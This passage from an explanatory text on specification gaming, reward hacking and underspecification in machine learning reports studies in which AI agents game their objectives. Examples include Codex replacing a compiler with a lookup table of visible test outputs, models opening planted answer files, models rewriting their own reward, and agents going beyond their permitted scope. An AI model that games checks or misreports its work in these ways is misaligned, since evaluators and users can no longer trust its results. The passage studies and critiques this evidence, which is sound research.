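For the braking system, V could be the share of pedestrians that the detector finds on test set A, which its developers use every week. H could be the share it finds in new encounters that an outside team keeps to itself. With invented figures, development might go like this:

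| Week | V (%) | H (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| 4 | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| 8 | 97 | 91 | 6 |
| 12 | 99 | 91 | 8 |
| 16 | 99.5 | 85 | 14.5 |

Between weeks 1 and 8 the gap triples, but the detector also finds more people in new encounters, so the work is worthwhile. From week 8 to week 12 further work achieves nothing, and after that it does harm. A team that saw only V would report progress throughout. Stopping as soon as the gap began to widen, however, would give up most of the improvement in H. H is therefore worth tracking as well as the gap. A small gap proves little, because a detector that never reports anybody scores zero on both measures and so has no gap.

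The better measure, H, is kept out of training partly because it is usually too slow or expensive to use thousands of times, for example when people have to review every encounter. H is also still a proxy, so a system trained on it could learn to exploit its faults too. Even a team that uses H only to choose between versions will, after enough choices, favour versions that happen to suit H, so it needs new hidden cases from time to time.

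### Other causes of a gap

A gap can come from overfitting, in which the detector learns peculiarities of the pictures in test set A that are not found elsewhere. The line between overfitting and gaming is blurred, but the remedies differ. More varied pictures help against overfitting, but they do not correct a measure that leaves out wheelchair users.

Chance produces gaps as well. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, present 30 programming tasks with an average of 59 visible and 93 hidden tests each. Suppose a program would pass 90 per cent of either kind in the long run, and treat the tests as random draws. The standard error of the gap is then

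> √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 59 + 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 93) ≈ 0.05

so a gap of up to about 10 points in either direction would be unremarkable. If a team keeps whichever version has the highest V, luck also pushes the gap upwards.

The hidden cases may be harder than the visible ones, in which case even a system that hasn't exploited the visible measure will score lower on them. A team can allow for this by running both measures on a system that cannot have exploited the visible one, such as a detector that another firm finished before test set A existed. If that detector also scores 6 points lower on the hidden encounters, a 6-point gap in the team's own system is no reason to suspect it of exploiting the measure.

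Finally, the second measure can be wrong. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks found many tests that rejected correct solutions. If a hidden test set contained such tests, a correct program would fail them and seem to have been written to exploit the visible ones. A gap between the two measures is therefore a reason to inspect what the system did, and only that inspection can show whether it exploited its objective.

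### From a boat race to sudden drops

The best-known early case is an agent that OpenAI described in 2016, which played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned to circle in one spot and hit the same targets whenever they reappeared, without finishing the race. In 2020, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a catalogue of such cases from many kinds of system. Because the catalogue is a collection of striking cases, it can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

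Pan and colleagues produced the behaviour on purpose. They trained agents on their nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, the control of a patient's blood sugar and the Atari game Riverraid. They then scored the agents on the true reward, and repeated this with larger and larger models. In the five cases where the true reward fell, the larger agents usually did better on the faulty reward and worse on the true one. In four of the five, the true reward dropped suddenly.

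One of the sudden drops came from rewarding high average speed when the actual goal was short journeys. The agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Smaller models merged the cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger models stopped the cars on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the people on the slip road were stuck. Nobody could have predicted this by extending the trend from the smaller models.

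Checking beforehand that the faulty and true rewards agree would not have helped much either. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most cases, even for the fully trained agents. The count of five harmful rewards also depends on how far they optimized each reward. A Riverraid reward that underweighted smooth flying looked harmless when they varied model size, but the true reward fell when they trained an agent on it for longer.

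In the blood-sugar case, whether the agent's behavior counts as a failure depends on the choice of second measure. The agent was rewarded for low medical risk, but Pan and colleagues took the true reward to be low cost, from the point of view of a patient with little money. Larger models gave more insulin, which reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure, although a patient with good insurance would probably prefer the larger model.

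For cases where nobody can measure the true reward, Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, which people have already checked, and treat large differences as suspicious. They measured how often a detector gave a bad agent a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The three detectors scored between 45 and 89 per cent across five tasks, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, so a large difference from the trusted agent was not a reliable sign that an agent was worse.

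### Programs that pass their tests

SpecBench applies the two-measure method to AI agents that write whole programs, from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature, while the hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query. Zhao and colleagues say the specification already requires every such combination, so a program that follows it should pass both sets of tests.

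They ran the agents roughly 2,000 times. Codex used OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a third agent, OpenCode, used several other models. Nearly all scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were very different. Claude Code had an average gap of about 43 to 48 points, depending on how the surrounding software selected which version of the program to develop further.

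Larger tasks produced larger gaps. The paper's summary gives the gap as growing 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The main text gives 27 points, and that figure is for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so it doesn't measure how fast a typical gap grows. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

The most blatant exploit came from Codex, which had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answer whenever one of those programs appeared. The table passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones,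 but the search software discarded it because the table scored higher.

Such exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a query needed them to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden results as reward hacking, but they also say this database was not a deliberate exploit. A programmer who lacked the skill to do better could have produced the same result. Their finding that weaker models "hack" more may therefore mostly reflect that weaker models are worse at building large programs.

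Adding visible tests narrowed the gap in some tasks and widened it in others. When the visible tests also covered combinations, the gap for one database task fell from 35 to 9 points, while the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, each worth about 9 points, so in a single run the improvement would equal about three tests.

Zhao and colleagues also scored a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, with a public collection of more than 900 test programs to test it against. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of their visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones. Most failures occurred because it accepted invalid programs, which the public collection doesn't include. But 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from that collection, so they were not hidden from this compiler. If it passed all 150, it passed about 66 per cent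 of the rest, which puts the gap between its scores on visible tests and tests that were new to it at about 31 points instead of 14.5.

An earlier study, included as an appendix to the same paper, tracked the gap between visible and hidden scores as agents kept working. The agents had to speed up small routines for graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the routine alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible gain but no hidden gain rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. Some of these cases probably involved no exploitation, because a routine that takes up 1 per cent of the running time can speed up the whole by only about 1 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

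The study also had agents review their own work at random moments for signs of gaming. With a 15 per cent chance of a review after each step, the share of such cases fell from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent, but with a chance of 10 or 20 per cent it stayed at about 80 per cent. It is hard to see why only the middle value would work, so part of the improvement may be luck.

### Training, effort and difficulty

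To find out what makes gaming more likely, researchers need tasks in which they can recognise it without reading thousands of programs. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which specific behaviours show that a model is gaming. In one, a model has to record confirmed sales on the last day of the quarter, but there are too few valid sales to meet its quota, so it can meet the quota only by recording an invalid one. In another, one of the files that should describe a task is empty, and the model games the specification if it makes up an answer. In two coding settings, one test requires a wrong result, so a model whose program passes every test has prioritised passing the tests over doing the task correctly.

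All the leading models in the study gamed the specification in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting result is that gaming increased after further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The study compared four pairs of open models, in which the second model was the first after such training. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms, which would raise a rate of 10 per cent to between 13.2 and 27 per cent.

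The average relative increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. This difference fits the idea that models learn to game tasks from faulty coding exercises in training, but greater skill could also explain part of it, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to game them. Zhao and colleagues cite a steeper rise from Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark (2026), from 0.6 to 13.9 per cent after reinforcement learning. This increase is 23-fold partly because the starting rate was so low, and training may not have caused all of it if the models also differed in other ways.

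More reasoning before each answer had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six models, and all six gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, though for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

Harder tasks also seem to increase gaming. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a small file system to text games such as Wordle and planted opportunities to cheat in it, such as a file containing the answer or a buggy rule-checking program. Software recorded whenever a model used one. When they allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, most of the five models cheated more often. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models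 cheated less under that kind of pressure.

Across 12 models and 21 games, the average cheating rate was 17.2 per cent, ranging from 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. The same model's rate could differ widely between opportunities, so a low rate for one kind of cheating does not guarantee a low rate for another. GLM-5.1 read a file with its opponent's secret instructions in 60 per cent of trials, but tampered with the opponent's instructions in only 5.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 never opened the answer file, but exploited the planted bugs in 28 per cent of trials.

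### When further training does not help

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether more reinforcement learning would correct the behaviour. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text that language models can read. Each puzzle that tests for gaming has a visible reward and a hidden one. In Boat Race, which resembles the CoastRunners case, the agent earns visible reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the hidden reward measures progress around the track. In one recorded game, GPT-5-mini, which had not been trained on the puzzle, began stepping on and off the same arrow tile. It kept doing this after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

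They then trained four open models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored poorly on both rewards and showed no such gap. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached a visible reward of about 22, but their hidden reward ended near 0, out of a maximum of about 50. The same training worked well on a puzzle with a correct reward, so the models could learn.

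Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces the better ones. If every attempt uses the nearest arrow tile, there is no full lap to reinforce. The researchers tried crediting individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, lengthening the memory and adding a bonus for randomness, but none of these solved the problem.

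This explanation fits Boat Race, where the visible reward can also reach about 50, so an agent that discovered laps would earn more of both rewards. It fits the Absent Supervisor puzzle less well, because the shortcut there carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, and the safe route is longer. An agent that explored both routes would still earn more visible reward by taking the shortcut when the supervisor is absent, so the reward itself has to change.

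"Does not correct" also needs some qualification. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden reward was very low before training and rose to about 10 in two of three runs with the second-largest model and to about 25 with the largest. The visible reward was about 15 points higher than the hidden reward each time. Training on the faulty reward improved the behaviour but left a gap between the two rewards, much like the first eight weeks in the invented example above.

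A good hidden score can also mislead. In a puzzle that tests whether an agent allows people to switch it off, one model scored almost perfectly because it mistook the tile that triggers the switch for an object to collect and walked into it.

### Why the rates differ

The studies define gaming differently, so their figures cannot go into one ranking.

| Study | What counts as gaming | What the figure measures |
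|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Passing visible tests but failing hidden ones | Difference between two pass rates |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | An unintended action that scores highly | Share of runs, or a difference between two situations |
| Çağatan and Zhao | High visible reward with low hidden reward | Two average rewards, in game points |
| Roth and colleagues | Using an opportunity that the researchers planted | Share of trials with at least one use |

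A model that cannot build a working database may have a large gap between its visible and hidden scores in SpecBench, even if it never looked for a loophole. Roth and colleagues count a model as cheating if it opens the answer file out of curiosity and then solves the puzzle honestly, though this would produce no such gap.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on what counts as one trial. In the main comparison by Roth and colleagues, a trial is a series of three games, and it counts as cheating if the model cheats in any of them. A model that cheated in 6 per cent of games, independently each time, would cheat in about 17 per cent of such trials. The measure used by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues has a different problem. In their setting, a model may withhold a link to a rating form from rude customers. They subtract the rate of withholding for friendly customers from the rate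 for rude ones and treat negative results as zero. If a model treats all customers alike, chance differences can then only raise its result above zero, so its average rate will be slightly positive.

Gaming also distorts measurements of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 it published a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR does not regard the figures as robust.

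The way evaluators score cheating can change the result substantially. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of one length, with 40 honest successes, 30 successes by cheating and 30 failures. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (40 out of 70) if the evaluators leave those attempts out, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Only the first method puts the model below 50 per cent. Each method rests on an assumption. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and leaving those attempts out assumes that the model cheated on tasks no harder than the rest. Counting cheating as success treats the visible score as if it measured what was needed, which is the mistake the evaluators were trying to detect.

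### Do artificial tasks invite gaming?

A model that opens a planted answer file may not have done anything wrong. In the main comparison by Roth and colleagues, the Wordle instructions do not forbid reading other files. They left this open on purpose, because real instructions never list everything that is forbidden. That justifies studying such cases, but it does not make every opened file a violation. They also found that a model that had cheated once almost always did so again, and take this as a sign of intent. However, the model's memory carried over between games, so it already had the answer's location and may still have treated reading the file as allowed.

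Much of the gaming in some settings seems to be a response to unclear instructions, since clearer ones reduced it. When Roth and colleagues explicitly forbade cheating, it became less common but did not stop. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of made-up answers in the data-entry setting fell below 3 per cent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 per cent. Instructions against specific exploits almost eliminated invalid sales but had less effect in the coding settings, and in real use nobody can name every exploit in advance.

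Çağatan and Zhao tested the same objection by telling one model that its goal in Boat Race was to complete laps. Its average hidden reward rose from −9 to 22, while another model reached 48 without being told the goal. They conclude that unclear instructions are not the main cause. But the comparison between the two models mainly shows that one is better at the puzzle. Telling the first model its goal closed just over half of the gap to the other model's score, a large effect for one sentence.

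SpecBench is less open to this objection because it contains no bait. The agents had a specification and a set of tests, as many programmers do, and the specification stated that users would combine the features. Such behaviour can also affect systems outside a test, as it did in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation went beyond their permitted scope.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) offers a more systematic way to judge such studies. It grades 19 studies on three kinds of validity: construct validity (whether a study measures what it claims to measure), content validity (whether it covers all aspects of what it claims to measure), and external validity (whether its results carry over to real use). Three of the reviewers scored each study as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient and settled differences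 by majority vote. No study was scored reasonable for external validity.

The reviewers rate reward hacking "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. They base this on the 2025 chess experiment with reasoning models and a 2024 study in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. In under 1 per cent of cases, the models in the 2024 study went on to rewrite their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. The reviewers stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so the rating does not cover the 2026 experiments.

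One more "reasonable" score for the chess study would also have changed the verdict on reward hacking as a whole. Under the review's rules, a property is "highly plausible" if one study has "reasonable" scores on at least two of the three kinds of validity and no study points the other way, but the chess study has only one such score. The reviewers admit that the scoring is subjective, and they did not keep the scorers strictly apart from assessments written by AI models.

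The newer experiments have different strengths on the same three questions. The text puzzles separate the visible reward from the hidden one cleanly but look nothing like real work. SpecBench is much closer to real work but mixes gaming with lack of skill. The eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cover more kinds of behaviour than either but leave out long tasks. Because these weaknesses differ, together the studies support the general point that gaming occurs in capable models, but they do not provide a rate that could be applied to a product.

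Artificial tasks can also make gaming look rarer than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very few cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test. However, for most of the models they could read only part of the reasoning or none of it, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in writing.

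## When the target is met and the need is not

A detector can meet its target without exploiting a loophole and still fail on the road. This can happen even if every label in its training data is right and it does as well on hidden test pictures as on visible ones. Usually, the data and the target don't fully determine how the detector should behave, and training determines the rest in a way nobody chose.

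### Fifty copies of one classifier

In a standard model of epidemics, the number of infected people at first grows each day at the rate

> β − 1/D

where β is how many people one infected person infects per day while almost everyone can still catch the disease, and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Case counts from the first weeks reveal this rate but not β and D themselves. To use illustrative values, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2, so both fit the early counts equally well. But with the first pair, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second only about 4.5 per cent. Fitting the early counts more carefully would not show which forecast is right.

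D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this model to introduce underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out cases of the same kind as the training data. An image classifier has millions of adjustable numbers instead of two, so the data can leave far more undetermined.

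To see whether this matters in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines all the chance choices in training. They then gave the copies a *stress test*, which probes behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. This one used the ordinary test photographs with heavy artificial damage. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger model that had first learned from a much bigger collection. The table gives the average percentage of pictures that the copies recognised, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

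| Pictures | ResNet-50 | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on undamaged photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy one standard deviation above the average recognised 22.1 per cent of the pixelated photographs, and a copy one below it recognised 17.3 per cent. Chance cannot explain this spread, because independent random errors on a test of 50,000 pictures would produce a standard deviation of no more than about 0.2 points. The larger model performed far better on damaged pictures on average, but its copies still differed, most of all when the contrast changed. Picking the copy with the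 best score on undamaged photographs would not have helped much, since that score was only weakly related to the scores on damaged ones.

A similar test of models that detect eye disease used photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies of the model gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth type could not have told from the ordinary test which copy it had received.

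Models can also fail in new conditions because the training data favour a cue that doesn't work there. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The ink helped to predict cancer in the training pictures, so training would favour using it whatever the seed. When the problem is underspecification, copies trained with different seeds fail differently, and some may do what people need. Retraining with several seeds is therefore a simple check for underspecification. If the copies disagree on a stress test by more than chance allows, the specification has left something open. Agreement doesn't rule out underspecification, because the copies share a design and built-in biases that may lead them all to the same behaviour.

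### What later studies found

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding and made it more precise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times with the same settings. The best and worst copies differed by 1.4 points on the ordinary test, but almost all of that gap was luck. Copies in the top quarter on one half of the test pictures were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Real differences appeared when the test pictures came from a different distribution than the training pictures. So a team that trains 20 copies of a detector and keeps the one with the best score on test set A may gain almost nothing, and still not know which copies work better in fog or at night.

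The order of the training examples alone can cause such differences. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes models trained to judge whether two shapes are the same. The two set-ups that did best on new kinds of shape were each trained five times, from identical starting values and with only the order of the data changed. One copy in one set-up and two in the other did substantially worse than the rest on all three new test sets.

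In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted six copies of a speech-to-text system on 460 hours of clear recordings, each with a different random seed. On new recordings of the same kind, the copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy that had done best on the clear recordings did worst.

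The seed also affected who the system served badly. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors in a separate collection, the six copies' error rates spanned 4.68 points. The margin of error that researchers would normally report for a single copy was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of recordings but not the choice of seed. More and harder training data helped. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the system compresses sound, and with 460 hours of training data, the seed mattered more than this design choice in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours, it mattered more in only 6. Training for longer on the same 460 hours did not help. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that six copies give only a rough idea of the spread.

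This also makes it harder to say that one product is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, once seeds are taken into account, researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence to claim that one model outperforms another. If the manufacturer of the braking system will install the exact detector it tested, a lucky seed does no harm, because that version goes into the cars. But if the supplier will retrain the detector every month, the manufacturer is buying a training procedure and should ask for test results from several copies trained with different seeds.

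### An agent that followed its partner

Underspecification can lead a system to act skilfully in new conditions but towards the wrong goal. In Shah and colleagues' main example of goal misgeneralization, an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changes each time, and the agent does not know it at the start. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. In training it often had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to continue in the same order after the partner had gone.

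The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, steering neatly around the obstacles but losing reward at one sphere after another, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its input included the reward it had just received, so it had the information it needed to stop following and look for the right order.

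The reward was correct throughout training, since it depended only on the spheres. But whenever the partner was present, following it meant visiting the spheres in the right order, so training could not distinguish the two behaviors.

Shah and colleagues count such a case as goal misgeneralization only if the model still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal in the new conditions. A "goal" here describes what the system does, and doesn't require the system to want anything or contain a representation of the goal. They also repeated an experiment by Di Langosco and colleagues with the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and usually ignored the coin when the researchers put it in the middle. When they trained a new agent with the coin at varying positions within the last fifth of the level,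 it went to the coin wherever it was. Slightly varying the coin's position was enough in this case, but designers can only vary the features they think of.

Many of these cases were built to show the effect, as Shah and colleagues point out, so they do not indicate how often it happens in ordinary products.

### Telling the failures apart

To find out why a system meets its target but fails in use, it helps to ask whether the feedback was correct during training and whether the system acts competently in the new conditions.

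| Feedback in training | Behaviour in the new conditions | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Competent, and good by the written objective | Misspecification, which includes the conditions for specification gaming |
| Correct | Competent, but towards something else | Goal misgeneralization |
| Correct | Stuck, random or erratic | Lack of ability in those conditions |

The agent with the misleading partner belongs in the second row. When the researchers instead flipped what the agent saw upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That case belongs in the third row.

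Three detectors for the braking system might all miss people in wheelchairs, for different reasons. The first was trained on wrong feedback, because the labellers never marked wheelchair users as pedestrians, and it reproduces their labels. The second had correct labels, but everybody in its training pictures was standing, so it generalised to the wrong category and reliably detects upright figures, including the dummies in shop windows. The third detects some wheelchair users and misses others without any pattern, and does the same with people on foot whenever it rains. An engineer can't distinguish these cases by counting the misses, and has to look at the labels and at what each detector does detect.

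Either question can be hard to answer. Shah and colleagues judge capability by how quickly engineers can tune a model to a task, but nobody has said how much tuning a model can need and still count as capable. If the second detector needs a few hundred thousand pictures of wheelchair users before it recognises them, its fault is better described as a lack of ability.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure came from the feedback or from how the system generalized from it. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. That looks like goal misgeneralization if the training questions were mostly innocent, because "give an informative answer" would then have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the people who rated answers during training had instructions to put helpfulness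 first and may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. To answer such a question about its own system, a team has to keep its training data and the instructions it gave its raters.

### Requirements left out of a prompt

Language models can show the same problem without further training. Shah and colleagues gave the model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of exactly two unknowns and then works out a sum such as j + o − 6. When they then asked for 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. They had instructed the model to give the value once all the variables were known, but every sample included at least one question.

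Developers who build products on language models put much of the specification into a *prompt*, the written instructions the model receives, and no prompt covers everything. A developer writing a prompt for a travel adviser may ask for a friendly tone but forget to mention visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to requirements developers leave out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining computer code and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts, a language model's suggestions about what might go wrong, and mistakes in actual outputs. Human annotators helped select them.

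Each test prompt contained 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A short program or a second language model checked every output against all 20. In a sample, the language-model verdicts matched people's 95.6 per cent of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average. Still, in 41.1 per cent of cases, the three models in this part of the study met the omitted requirement in at least 98 per cent of outputs, which the study counts as a correct guess. The rate of correct guesses was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather if it might affect the trip. Even the 22.9 per cent may be too high, because the language-model checkers passed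 any output to which the condition did not apply. All these rates are also imprecise, because a checker that disagrees with people in 4.4 per cent of cases cannot reliably tell 98 per cent from 96.

These guesses were fragile. Changing which other requirements were in the prompt altered the results for omitted requirements more than twice as much as for stated ones. Changing the model had a similar effect. Yang, Shi and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Between versions, performance fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of omitted requirements, almost twice the proportion for stated ones. After a small update of GPT-4o, from May to August 2024, product descriptions became 48 per cent less likely to be easy to skim. The prompt had never mentioned skimming, so a developer who had found nothing wrong when testing the old version would have had no warning.

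Writing down every requirement did not solve the problem for these models either. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met an average of 85.0 per cent of them and Llama 3.3 met 79.7 per cent. Some requirements conflicted, but the models simply neglected others. For example, GPT-4o nearly stopped using analogies to explain code. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these percentages probably understate how well current models follow long lists. The researchers also wrote the test prompts themselves and did not observe developers at work.

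A prompt can reasonably leave out what the model already does, as long as the tests still cover it. A travel adviser that reminds people about visas today does so because of its model's training, and the next version of the model may not.

### Building tests for separate capabilities

A *capability test* measures the failure rate on cases that require one capability, such as recognising people in wheelchairs, so it may show a difference between two detectors with the same score on test set A. Setting a separate limit for each group prevents an average from hiding a known weakness. A capability test differs from this because its cases can come from a different kind of data than that used for the overall target.

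*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) popularised the idea with CheckList, a method for testing language software that was taken from ordinary software testing. The tester draws up a grid with capabilities, such as handling negation, on one side and types of test on the other. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types. A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases that the system should get right, such as clear pictures of one person in a wheelchair. An *invariance test* changes something that should make no difference, such as the colour of a coat. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, the detector's confidence should not fall if the person in the picture comes closer.

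In one trial, the team responsible for a commercial product that judges whether a text is favourable used CheckList to find new faults in a model they had already tested extensively. In another, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many faults. These results show that CheckList is good for finding faults, but they do not show how many faults remained.

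In their earlier paper on capabilities, Yang and colleagues name four ways to turn a capability into test cases. They leave the relative costs to future research, so the last two columns here are rough judgements for the braking system.

| Method | Example | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing existing data | Pick out the test pictures that show children | Low if the pictures already have age labels | There may be too few cases, or none |
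| Transforming inputs | Add artificial rain to pictures taken in dry weather | Low, since most of the old labels still apply | Artificial rain may not look like real rain |
| Filling in templates | Generate simulated crossings from one pattern, varying age, clothes and direction | Some days of work on the pattern, then little per case | Every case repeats the pattern's mistakes |
| Collecting new data | Film people in wheelchairs on real streets | High: time, consent and labelling | The sample will usually be small |

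The cheap methods are useful for finding faults early, when a false alarm wastes an hour of an engineer's time. Before release, a team has more reason to pay for new pictures, at least for capabilities where a failure could kill someone. The team also needs to check transformed pictures by eye. If artificial fog completely hides a person, the old label is wrong, and the test penalises a detector for missing them.

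### A hundred review classifiers

Yang and colleagues ran their experiment with product reviews to find out whether capability tests help predict performance elsewhere. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT, with different seeds, to judge reviews of home and kitchen goods. The copies were similarly accurate on such reviews, but their accuracy varied on reviews of ten other kinds of product, such as films and television.

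The researchers chose eight capabilities, including handling negation, comparisons and words that strengthen a judgement, such as "really". For each, they selected the home and kitchen reviews that contained certain keywords and measured every model's accuracy on them. Then, for each of the ten other kinds of product, they fitted a formula of the form

> accuracy elsewhere = a + b × accuracy at home + c₁ × result on test 1 + … + c₈ × result on test 8

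and compared it with the same formula without the eight tests. Adding variables nearly always improves the fit a little, even if they are meaningless, so they used adjusted R², a measure of fit that includes a penalty for each extra variable. For five of the ten kinds of product, the capability tests made the fit significantly better. Random selections of reviews and random numbers in place of the tests gave no similar improvement. The tests also tended to help more for products whose reviews were less like those of kitchen goods.

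This is encouraging, because the test cases all came from familiar data and took almost no effort to select. But for the other half of the products, the tests added no significant information. The formula was also fitted to 100 models whose accuracy elsewhere the researchers had already measured, and a team with those measurements does not need the prediction. To be useful in practice, a formula fitted on one set of models or products would have to work for another, which the experiment did not establish.

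Keyword slices are a crude way to test a capability. A slice built on the word "not" would include "The delivery was not late and I love this pan", but a model can classify that review correctly from "love" alone. A high score on such reviews does not prove that the model can handle negation. Yang and colleagues considered more careful ways to build the tests but gave them up because they required much more manual work. They suspect that most people would do the same.

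The capabilities also overlapped, so some tests added little once others were in the formula. Other tests complemented each other. The test on words such as "refuse" or "doubt", which can reverse a judgement, improved the prediction in 20 per cent of cases by itself, and adding the test on phrases like "should have" improved it further in 40 per cent. Models that did better on a capability sometimes did worse elsewhere. Eight tests can therefore provide much less information than eight independent tests would, and adding up the passes would give a misleading total.

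### When a detector passes

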